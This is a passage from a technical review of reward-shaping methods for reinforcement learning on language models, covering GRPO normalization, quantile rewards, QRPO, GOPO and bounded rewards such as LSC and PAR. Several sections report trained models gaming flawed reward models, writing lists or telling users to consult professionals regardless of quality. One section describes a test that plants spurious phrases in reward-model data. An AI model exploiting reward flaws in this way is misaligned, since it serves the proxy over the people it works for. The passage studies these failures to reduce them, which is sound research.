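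| Divisor | GSM8K, easier part | GSM8K, harder part | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| The batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Standard deviations across runs were between 0.4 and 1.5 points. On the harder part of GSM8K, per-prompt division scored about seven points higher than no division after 300 steps, but only about three points higher after 500. This is consistent with per-prompt division speeding up learning, but the results don't show whether it would produce a better final policy after much longer training.

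At seven billion parameters, the benefit of per-prompt division depended on the training set. In a single run on the harder MATH problems, per-prompt division scored about six points higher than no division on AMC, a set of competition problems. On a training set that the model could already solve 68 percent of the time, three runs per method gave 85.9 percent with per-prompt division, 85.4 percent with division by the batch's standard deviation and 86.1 percent with no division. Ge and colleagues attribute the tie to the small number of unsolved problems, which had similar success rates and therefore similar divisors.

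A fourth method in that experiment helps separate the effect of step size from the effect of how pressure is shared among prompts. IS-GRPO keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to its estimated standard deviation. In the idealized version, a prompt with half the spread gets twice the multiplier but appears half as often, so the two effects cancel and the average update points in the same direction as it would without division. IS-GRPO scored 87.1 percent, one point above undivided training, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs for each. The gain is small, but it shows that a developer can accept the curvature argument without adopting the arcsine objective, by fitting the length of each step to the prompt while still aiming for the highest average success rate.

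### Small differences in practice

Other direct comparisons have found little difference. Heckel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles. Its success rate started at about 2.5 percent and levelled off near 74 percent with both GRPO and RLOO. Weightings that favour hard prompts more strongly did better in the same setting. On models that had already learned to reason from worked examples, they saw no notable difference among the methods.

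Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps with groups of eight. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6 percent in one. Hou treats the difference as within run-to-run variation. The small group size may partly explain this result, since it limits the reweighting to a factor of 1.5. The short training run may explain more, since Ge and colleagues saw a difference between their methods only after about 100 steps.

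Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 have not converged on one divisor. In a comparison of ten methods, Fontana and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO as dividing by the group's standard deviation. DAPO discards unanimous groups but still divides within the rest. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as the default for its reasoning experiments, while *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that searches for documents. Hu and colleagues report that ScaleRL, a large study of such training, compared divisors in experiments on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and found the batch's standard deviation slightly better than each prompt's in efficiency and final performance. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, kept the division for R1 but dropped it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

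## Replacing scores with ranks (quantile rewards)

Z-scoring makes the policy move equally far on every prompt only if the rewards are Gaussian. Replacing scores with ranks removes this dependence on the shape of the distribution. An answer's reward then depends only on its rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, so the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 however the original scores were distributed.

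### From scores to ranks

The procedure adds one stage before training. For each prompt, the reference policy writes K answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer stores the scores. During training, a new answer's reward is the share of the stored scores that it equals or beats. If the reference policy wrote 100 meal plans for prompt B and a new plan outscores 83 of them, its quantile reward is 0.83. A new answer to prompt A, the punctuation exercise, also gets 0.83 if it outscores 83 of 100 reference answers, even though its raw score is above the average by only a quarter as much.

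Ranks depend only on how the scores order a prompt's answers, so using ranks removes both the constant C(x), which preference data cannot determine, and any difference in scale between prompts.

Suppose K is very large and no two answers tie. By definition, 30 percent of the reference policy's answers score at or below the 30th percentile, so 30 percent of them have a quantile reward of 0.3 or less. The same holds for every other percentage, which means that the quantile reward u is uniformly distributed on [0, 1] for every prompt. The optimal policy reweights the reference answers by exp(u/β), and its properties follow from simple integrals:

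Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

E_{π*}[u] = 1/(1 − e^(−1/β)) − β

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_{π*}[u]/β − log Z.

None of them contains the prompt x. An answer at quantile u outscores a share u of the reference policy's answers, so the average quantile reward is also the win rate, the probability that an answer from the new policy outscores a fresh answer from the reference policy. When β is 0.1 or less, the win rate is very nearly 1 − β and the KL is very nearly log(1/β) − 1.

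| β | Win rate on every prompt | KL on every prompt | Share of reference answers that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.04 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.30 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3.61 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 1% |

Replacing scores with ranks is the purest form of equal pressure, and it ignores how much better the better answers are. With Gaussian scores and β = 0.1, moving 1.30 nats on each prompt raises the mean score by about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.75 points on A and 3.0 on B. With the same total movement, raw rewards could gain 4.7 points, almost all of them on B. Ranks therefore gain about 20 percent less than raw rewards, while z-scores gain 14 percent less. The extra loss from ranks occurs within each prompt, because a step from the 98th to the 99th percentile adds the same reward as a step from the 50th to the 51st, although in a bell curve it covers about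 eleven times as many points. Ranks also discard the strength of people's preferences, which matters most on disputed prompts.

### Best-of-N sampling and IPO

A developer can apply equal pressure without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chosen answer lies at or below quantile u only if all N answers do, which has probability u^N. Its density is therefore N·u^(N−1), which gives

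KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, win rate = N/(N + 1).

Neither the win rate nor the KL divergence depends on the prompt. The best of nine answers wins 90 percent of the time with a KL of 1.31 nats, while quantile rewards reach the same win rate with 1.30 nats. No policy can reach it with a lower KL than quantile rewards, because exponential reweighting gives the highest average reward for any given KL. Best-of-N is also the exact optimum for a different reward, log u with β = 1/(N − 1), because exp((N − 1)·log u) is u^(N−1). Several methods use this equivalence to train a policy that imitates best-of-N in a single sample.

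The KL formula log N − (N − 1)/N is accurate only when a prompt has many distinct answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound and gives an example in which, as N grows, the KL levels off at log 2 and the win rate at 75 percent. Two equally likely answers, one better than the other, produce these limits. Once best-of-N almost always returns the better answer, increasing N changes little. Equal pressure across prompts therefore stops having much effect early on those with few possible answers.

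IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which trains directly on pairs of answers, has the same optimum as training with quantile rewards, though the match is exact only if the higher-scoring answer always wins. IPO maximizes the win rate over the reference policy minus β times the KL divergence from it, and in that case the win rate equals the average quantile reward. If annotators instead split 60 to 40 on every pair, all win probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the IPO optimum stays much closer to the reference policy.

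### InfAlign: ranks with ordinary reinforcement learning

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rank-based training method called calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning. The method first calibrates the rewards by replacing them with quantiles estimated from K = 100 reference answers per prompt. It then applies an increasing function Φ to the quantiles and trains on the result with PPO.

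Developers can choose the function Φ to match how people will use the model. If a developer plans to sample four answers and show only the best, training with a function that rises steeply near the top, such as e^(10u), improves that best answer more than training for ordinary win rate does at the same KL. When an attacker may sample repeatedly until the model produces something harmful, the worst answer matters most, and −e^(−10u) penalizes the lowest ranks most heavily. Methods that train for the best of k samples on quantile rewards have a similar purpose.

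Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any given Φ and with no tied answers, the KL and win rate at the optimum are the same for every prompt, reward model and reference policy. The choice of Φ therefore shifts pressure only between better and worse answers to the same prompt. Matrenok and colleagues give a special case in which Φ turns the uniform ranks into a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The KL is then 1/(2β²) on every prompt, as it is for z-scored Gaussian rewards.

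Balashankar and colleagues ran experiments with PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization. A larger model, which predicted human preferences with about 77 percent accuracy, served as judge. The baselines were PPO on raw rewards, IPO, and two methods that imitate best-of-N, BonBon and BOND. They varied β and compared win rates at each level of KL. Plain ranks, without further transformation, gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than every baseline on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best baseline on summarization. The exponential functions raised the best-of-4 win rate over the best baseline by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and 8 percent on summarization, and raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5 percent on harmlessness. Calibration took about 29 percent of the total training time.

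The comparison with raw-reward PPO is fairly clean because only the reward changed. But win rate is a favourable measure for ranks because it counts a win on the punctuation exercise as much as a win on the diabetic's meal plan, which is the same assumption that justifies equal pressure. The judge's average raw score on the helpfulness task is more persuasive evidence, and it was also higher with ranks at a given KL. In a controlled comparison with a version of GRPO that also drew 100 answers per prompt, the two methods had similar win rates, so ranks may add little to what normalizing within each prompt already achieves.

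Balashankar and colleagues also argue that reward models need calibration. For each of ten prompts, they plotted the scores of 100 answers against the answers' ranks. Most plots strayed from a straight line, by amounts that varied with the prompt. This shows that the distribution of scores differs between prompts, but not that the scores are wrong, because a perfect measure of quality could produce the same plots.

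Their evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking comes from testing reward models, without training a policy on them. They added a fixed phrase to the start of the preferred answers in the training data, "Sure" for helpfulness and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. In the test data they put the phrase on the rejected answers instead, so a reward model that had learned to reward the phrase would tend to score the rejected answer higher. The calibrated models were more accurate on this test than the uncalibrated ones.

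That result is hard to attribute to the ranks themselves. Balashankar and colleagues prove that calibration preserves the order of the answers to a prompt. If accuracy means picking the preferred answer of a pair, exact calibration cannot change it, and calibration from a finite sample can change it only by turning some clear choices into ties. The improvement must come from something else, such as a difference in how they trained or scored the two kinds of reward model. This experiment does not test whether a policy trained on ranks exploits a flawed reward less than one trained on raw scores.

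### QRPO: regression on single answers

Ranks also remove the need to estimate Z(x). A developer who knew Z(x) could train on single answers, by fitting β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to its value at the optimum, r(x, y) − β log Z(x). For raw rewards this is hopeless. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with Gaussian rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z(x) would take more than 10⁴⁰ sampled answers per prompt. Quantile rewards make Z a known constant, β(e^(1/β) − 1). Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), minimizes the squared error

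( u − β log Z − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )².

The answers can come from any source, including an existing dataset. At β = 0.1, the term β log Z is 0.77, so training aims to make an answer more likely if it outranks more than 77 percent of the reference answers and less likely if it outranks fewer. The best possible answer should become ten times as likely, and the worst about 2,200 times less likely. These targets are the same for every prompt.

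Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that train on pairs of answers. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns only from which answer won, SimPO is a related method that adjusts for answer length, and REBEL fits the difference between the two answers' raw rewards. They trained 225 models with each method. The table gives the best models' length-corrected win rates, in percent, on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

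| Model and training data | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO raised the average from 20.9 to 32.7 percent. DPO reached 30.2, REBEL 26.1 and SimPO 22.3. Standard deviations across runs were 1.0 to 1.8 points and the test set had just over a hundred problems, so QRPO's lead over DPO is suggestive, while its leads over REBEL and SimPO are clear.

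REBEL is the most relevant baseline here because it uses raw reward differences with a single β, and QRPO beat it in all five comparisons. But QRPO also fits single answers where REBEL fits pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of equalizing the prompts. The chat experiments also departed from the theory. QRPO used one reference answer per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With a single reference answer, the quantile reward can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the new answer lost or won. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, for which the optimal policy would win 99.97 percent of comparisons and be 7.1 nats from the reference policy. At such a low β, the targets make nearly all the training answers less likely, and the model improves only if the probability they lose happens to go to better answers. Matrenok and colleagues saw rapid early gains followed by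 sharp deterioration, and they advise against this setting when training a model for many tasks at once.

They also looked for length bias, the tendency of trained models to favour longer answers regardless of quality. For each Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, they checked how the change in an answer's probability during training related to how much longer it was than the reference answers to the same prompt. DPO and SimPO favoured longer answers, while QRPO and REBEL did not. Since REBEL doesn't use ranks, the likely explanation is one that Matrenok and colleagues propose, which is that their reward model already corrected for length and turning its scores into simple wins and losses removed the correction. On UltraFeedback, QRPO's Llama model won 65.6 percent of comparisons before the adjustment for length and 49.8 percent after it, which suggests that its answers there had grown longer.

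*Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, describes aligning the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions with a length-normalized form of QRPO. This performed about as well as DPO on the smaller model and better on the larger one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes using DPO instead to align the next generation to preferences.

As the trained policy improves, almost all its answers outrank those stored from a fixed reference policy, and the quantile rewards bunch together near 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training. This spreads the rewards out again, but it also restores full alignment pressure on every prompt, including those where even the lowest-ranked answer was already good.

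### Ranking the answers in each training group

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (*GOPO*; Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) updates the comparison at every step. It modifies GRPO by replacing the z-scores in each group with evenly spaced ranks from +2 to −2. A group of eight answers always gets the advantages ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. Suppose seven answers score almost the same and the eighth scores far higher. Z-scoring gives the outlier +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. GOPO gives the outlier +2 and spreads the other seven from +1.43 to −2, so most of the update depends on differences that may be noise.

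Choi and colleagues argue that reward models are more reliable at ranking answers than at measuring how much better one is than another, because they learn from comparisons. They used GOPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarization and chat, and used GPT-5 to compare the answers with those of models trained with GRPO for the same number of steps. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52 and 61 percent of the comparisons on summarization and between 46 and 59 percent on chat. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, and its answers at that point were roughly as good as those of the fully trained GRPO model.

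Part of this speed comes from larger advantages. In a group of eight, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, so GOPO's advantages are typically 31 percent larger. When the objective includes a KL penalty, larger advantages have much the same effect as a lower β. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's KL rises faster, and they compared the models at equal steps rather than equal KL. The experiments therefore show that GOPO trains faster, but not whether ranks produce better answers at the same KL.

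### The error in estimated ranks

With finite K, the quantile reward is an estimate. Balashankar and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound its error: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all possible answers to a prompt are within

√( log(2/δ) / (2K) )

of the true quantiles. For K = 100 and δ = 0.05 this is about 0.14. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes an answer's weight by a factor of almost four. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 18,400 reference answers per prompt.

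The bound covers the worst answer, and typical errors are smaller. For an answer at true quantile u, the estimate has a standard error of √(u(1 − u)/K). With K = 100, that is 0.05 in the middle of the distribution and 0.03 at the 90th percentile. With K = 3, it is 0.17 at the 90th percentile. All answers that beat all K references also get the same estimate, and a low β puts most of the optimal policy's probability on such answers. At β = 0.001, the average answer under the optimal policy should outrank 99.9 percent of reference answers, and a sample of 100 is too small to measure a rank that high.

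More reference answers helped QRPO when its training answers came from the reference policy. When they came from a stronger model, one or three references were nearly enough, because most of the good answers beat all the references. But the ranks then give little information about which of the strong answers is best.

### Ties can undo the equalization

Ranks are uniformly distributed only if answers rarely tie. When a checker returns only 0 or 1, all answers with the same score tie, so the result depends on how the method counts ties. Balashankar and colleagues count a tie as half a win, while Matrenok and colleagues count it as a full win because their quantile is the share of answers that a given answer equals or beats.

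Take a prompt with success rate p. A correct answer beats the share 1 − p of reference answers that are wrong and ties with the share p that are correct. A wrong answer beats none and ties with the share 1 − p. The reward gap between correct and wrong answers is therefore

ties as half: (1 − p + p/2) − (1 − p)/2 = 1/2

ties as full: 1 − (1 − p) = p.

Counting ties as half makes success worth 1/2 more than failure on every prompt. This is equivalent to using the raw 0/1 rewards with β doubled, so the transform doesn't shift pressure between prompts. Counting ties as full makes success worth more on prompts the model already solves. The table shows the optimum for both rules at β = 0.1.

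| Success rate before | Gap, ties as half | Gap, ties as full | Success rate after, half | Success rate after, full | KL, half | KL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.011 | 2.09 | under 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Neither rule moves the prompts equally far. With full ties, training barely improves the hard prompt, whose success rate rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The easy prompt has a much larger reward gap but can move only 0.01 nats before every answer is correct. The bias toward easy prompts is clearer in the gradient. In the policy with one adjustable log-odds per prompt, the initial gradient is the gap times p(1 − p), or p²(1 − p), which is 99 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.01. A third rule, counting only strict wins, would make the gap 1 −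 p and reverse that ratio.

Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate version of QRPO for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, where the usual constant would be badly wrong. With that constant and β = 0.1, the training target would make a top-ranked answer ten times as likely, which is impossible if half the answers already share the top rank. The separate version estimates how often the reference policy earns each reward and computes Z(x) from those frequencies. This corrects the target but keeps the gap at p, so training still neglects hard prompts. For LeetCode, they avoided most ties by rewarding the share of tests passed, typically out of about a hundred, instead of a single pass or fail. Programs that fail every test still tie, and so do programs that pass them all.

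## Stopping the push once an answer is good enough

Z-scores and quantile rewards never treat a prompt as finished. Even if every answer to the punctuation exercise (prompt A) is excellent, training still moves the policy toward the highest-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues proposed a reward that levels off once an answer is good enough. Their log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transform replaces the raw reward r with

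u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference answer to that prompt. The reference answer marks the level that counts as good enough, and it need not come from the reference policy.

### Deriving the transform

Bradley–Terry rewards predict which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good. Wang and colleagues therefore define an answer as good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference answer, which has probability σ(r − r_ref). The goal of alignment is then to sample from the reference policy's answers on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, the target is

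π(y | x, good) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ).

Training on any reward u leads to a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β). With β = 1, this matches the target if exp(u) = σ(r − r_ref), so the transform is u = log σ(r − r_ref). With β = 0.1, the optimal policy weights each answer by σ(r − r_ref)^10, the probability that it would win all ten of ten independent comparisons with the reference answer.

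The slope of u with respect to r is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the annotator would prefer the reference answer.

| Reward minus reference | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 98% | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The transform preserves almost all of a one-point gain in raw reward when an answer is well below the reference, and almost none of it when the answer is well above. In the earlier example of answers that beat a benchmark 99 and 99.9 percent of the time, raw rewards with β = 1 multiply the odds in favour of the better answer by ten, while transformed rewards multiply them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. For two poor answers with a 1 and a 10 percent chance of beating the reference, the multiplier is 11 with raw rewards and 10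 with transformed ones, so the transform hardly changes the push towards the better answer.

The experiments used KL weights much smaller than 1. For helpfulness, β ran from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the transform, which puts the multiplier for the 99 and 99.9 percent answers between 1.07 and 1.56. With raw rewards, β ran from about 0.09 to 0.29, and the multiplier was at least 3,300. So the transformed reward is not quite flat at the top, but the contrast with raw rewards is larger than in the example.

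### Which prompts keep their pressure

The effect on each prompt depends on where the reference comes from. Suppose the reference is a polite refusal and the reward measures harmlessness. The model's average answer scores 3 points above the refusal on a request for a cake recipe and 3 points below it on a request for a cruel joke. Rewards on both prompts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the KL at the optimum for these prompts, and for prompts A and B when the reference is instead at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's own answers.

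| Prompt | Reference | KL, raw rewards, β = 0.1 | KL, transformed, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | Refusal, 3 points below average | 50 | 0.12 |
| Cruel joke | Refusal, 3 points above average | 50 | 6.8 |
| A (punctuation) | Own 85th percentile | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| B (meal plan) | Own 85th percentile | 200 | 2.8 |

With raw rewards, the first two prompts move equally far because they have the same spread. With the transform, the cruel joke moves more than fifty times as far as the cake recipe. The pressure then depends on a third measure of room for improvement, the distance to a fixed standard.

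A percentile reference is set so that 85 percent of the initial answers to each prompt fall below it, so every prompt starts with room to improve. At β = 0.1, the transform narrows the ratio between A and B from 16 to about 1.5, close to the equal pressure that quantile rewards apply. At β = 1, the ratio is still about 13, because the policy moves too little to reach the flat part of the curve.

The transform also reduces how far the policy moves overall at a given KL weight β. Wang and colleagues needed smaller weights to reach the same KL as with raw rewards, which they explain by noting that a reward stops adding to the KL once it saturates.

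### Choosing the reference

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, within the model's reach, and in a range where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". No stock answer works as a reference for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They then set the reference at the 85th percentile, which is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean if the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution.

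A single reference value for all prompts fails because preference data don't determine each prompt's offset C(x). For one prompt, a value of 0 may be above the rewards of all the answers, so the transformed reward is almost linear and training behaves as it does with raw rewards. For another, 0 may be below all the rewards, so the transformed reward has already levelled off and training stops before the answers improve.

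An ablation on helpfulness supports this explanation. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using raw rewards. Centring the rewards without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because centring doesn't change the optimum. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generation, describes a similar failure. Its reward model produced scores far from zero, and an uncentred sigmoid compressed them so much that training stalled. The paper's final method uses raw scores and clips the advantages instead.

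A global threshold can work if the training data give it the same meaning on every prompt. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, trained a cost model on preferences and on labels marking each answer safe or unsafe, so a cost above zero means an answer is unsafe, whatever the prompt. They warn against applying such a threshold to the average cost. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which passes even though the second answer is unsafe. Their penalty is max(cost, 0) for each answer, which stays at zero once an answer is safe. In one experiment, the starting model met the average threshold although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training on the average did not improve safety further, while the per-answer penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

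*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead sets one threshold for all prompts by comparing reward model scores with a judge's verdicts. GPT-4, the judge, rated about 90 percent of answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless. That figure is an average over prompts, so the remaining 10 percent could be concentrated on a few prompts where −12 is too low.

### The experiments of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on PaLM-2-XXS, the smallest version of a Google model that is now several generations old. They trained it with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models of only 220 million parameters. They measured win rates with two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a prompted PaLM-2 model. Under both judges, the transform gave higher win rates than raw rewards at every level of KL.

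With the larger reward model, an answer won on helpfulness only if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. This test favours the transform, which aims for the same threshold. The PaLM-2 judge's agreement is more persuasive because that judge compared answers with ordinary ones from the starting model.

At roughly equal KL, training on the transformed reward produced fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as less underfitting and less reward hacking. They also counted how often answers showed two habits that the reward models scored highly regardless of quality. Models trained for helpfulness on raw rewards increasingly wrote lists, and those trained for harmlessness told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both habits were much less common with the transform.

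The transform also changes how rewards for different qualities combine. Suppose one answer has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45 percent chance on helpfulness and a 99 percent chance on harmlessness. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. With the transform, adding rewards multiplies the probabilities, so at β = 1 the balanced answer gains a factor of 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8, over the other. Extra harmlessness can no longer make up for poor helpfulness. In the experiments, this gave better results even when a reward model picked the best of several answers, without any training that could exploit its errors.

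### Bounded rewards since then

The LSC transform has an upper limit but no lower one. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward on both sides with Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses the sigmoid itself, σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more answers from the reference policy. Near the top, PAR is almost the same curve as LSC. At 5 points below the reference, however, LSC's slope is still 0.99 while PAR's is under 0.01, so PAR barely distinguishes between very poor answers.

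The table shows results for Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, after one epoch of PPO training with a KL weight of 0.005. The first column is the length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, and the second is a score out of ten on MT-Bench, another chat test.

| Reward | Win rate, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Standardized with a running mean and deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
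| LSC | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

LSC prevented the collapse seen with raw rewards but not reward hacking, since its win rate still declined during training. One reason may be the very low KL weight. At β = 0.005, going from a 99 to a 99.9 percent chance of beating the reference multiplies an answer's odds by about six, even after the transform. The multiple is about the same for PAR, so the flat top cannot explain why PAR did better than LSC. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that bounded rewards are easier to learn for PPO's critic, a second network that predicts rewards during training.

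Simple rescaling divides all rewards by their overall range, which acts like a larger β and leaves the relative pressure on different prompts unchanged. It still came within four points of PAR, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making rewards smaller rather than from levelling them off. Levelling off may matter more in long runs, since the win rate in a second epoch fell with simple rescaling but stayed high with PAR.

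Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's implied win probabilities with a separate judge's verdicts. The two agreed until the implied probability reached about 0.8, and higher values gave little information about quality. This is direct evidence for flattening the top of the scale.

PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic to stabilize. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAR slowed the decline and ended with a win rate near 62 percent, compared with 52 percent for raw rewards. On Qwen3-4B, raw rewards finished slightly ahead, at 84 percent to 81. GRPO also divides the shaped rewards by each group's standard deviation, which can undo the saturation by magnifying tiny differences between good answers. A developer who wants training to ease off on good answers should therefore avoid z-scoring the shaped rewards within each prompt.

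Other methods apply the idea to whole objectives. GDPO z-scores each reward separately. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends it by multiplying each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of the available range. With γ = 1, if 95 percent of answers have the right format and 40 percent are correct, correctness counts twelve times as much as format. The method was more accurate than plain GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, each based on one training run. However, the factor measures only the gap between the average and maximum reward, so an objective keeps its full weight even if the model cannot improve on it. *Focal Reward* (2026) applies a similar adjustment to the separate criteria of a grading rubric.

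### When "good enough" is wrong

For an answer exactly as good as the intended reference, the slope should be 0.5. If the reference value is 2 points too low, the slope drops to 0.12, and training may leave answers to that prompt only partly improved. If it is 2 points too high, the slope rises to 0.88, and training behaves much as it does with raw rewards, including the tendency toward reward hacking.

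A more serious problem with a percentile reference is that it only measures an answer against what the model could already do. If nearly all of a weak model's meal plans ignore carbohydrates, the plan at its 85th percentile may still be dangerous for someone with diabetes, yet training pushes less once the policy reaches that level. On prompt A, training keeps trying to improve answers that were fine from the start. A fixed answer of known quality avoids both problems, but someone has to supply one for every kind of prompt.

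The right threshold also depends on how far training may move the policy. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which reward between 0 and B would produce the policy with the highest average true reward. The KL cannot exceed B/β, and the best reward is 0 below a threshold set for each prompt and B above it. This threshold equals the average true reward of the resulting policy, so it is higher when the policy can reach a higher true reward. With Gaussian rewards, it falls at about the 78th percentile of the original answers if B is twice β, and at the 97th if B is five times β.

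They tested a smoothed version that steers a model as it writes, without training it. With Qwen3-8B and one steering method, its average reward was 3.37, compared with 3.18 when the threshold was the mean of the original answers, 3.10 with raw rewards and 2.96 with a simple cap. The same reward model did the steering and the scoring, so these figures can't rule out reward hacking. GPT-4 rated its answers better than or tied with those from raw rewards about two thirds of the time.

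Flattening the top of the scale also removes the difference between good and excellent answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the LSC paper, argues that this difference matters most. It proves that, for quantile rewards, errors among the best answers do the most damage, because the optimal policy puts most of its probability there. To grade those answers more accurately, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and refine it by comparing strong answers from other models. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7 percent with the initial rubrics to 34.4 percent with the refined ones. Refining with a single pair of answers gave 26.5 percent if they came from a strong model and 22.4 percent if they came from a weaker one, which suggests that a weak model's answers are also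 a poor basis for grading standards.

Even so, the refined rubrics matched the judge's preferences on fewer than half the pairs of high-quality answers, counting ties as errors, compared with about 70 percent of pairs of weaker answers. Flattening the reward is safer while grading of high-quality answers is this unreliable, but it gives up further improvement once the grader can identify excellent answers.

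Two studies show that training can still help when scores are already high. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic model whose comments help an agent revise its work. Giving extra reward for improving attempts that already scored highly worked better than rewarding all gains equally, especially on a shopping task where scores were often near the maximum. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) addresses prompts on which every answer in a GRPO group earns the same high reward, which leaves no training signal. Adding constructed wrong answers with plausible errors restored the signal and raised the average performance of two Qwen3 models.

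## Pushing harder on prompts the model rarely gets right

A reward that levels off saves effort on prompts whose answers are already good. Prompts that the model almost always gets wrong have the furthest to improve, yet group-relative methods such as GRPO often get no training signal from them, because these methods learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all N sampled answers fail with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.01 and eight answers, this happens 92 percent of the time, and every advantage is then zero. A developer would need about 230 samples to have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

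### Groups in which every answer fails

Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect waste computing time, and they become more common as the model learns to solve more of its training problems. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) therefore discards them and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Training reached the same performance sooner with this filter.

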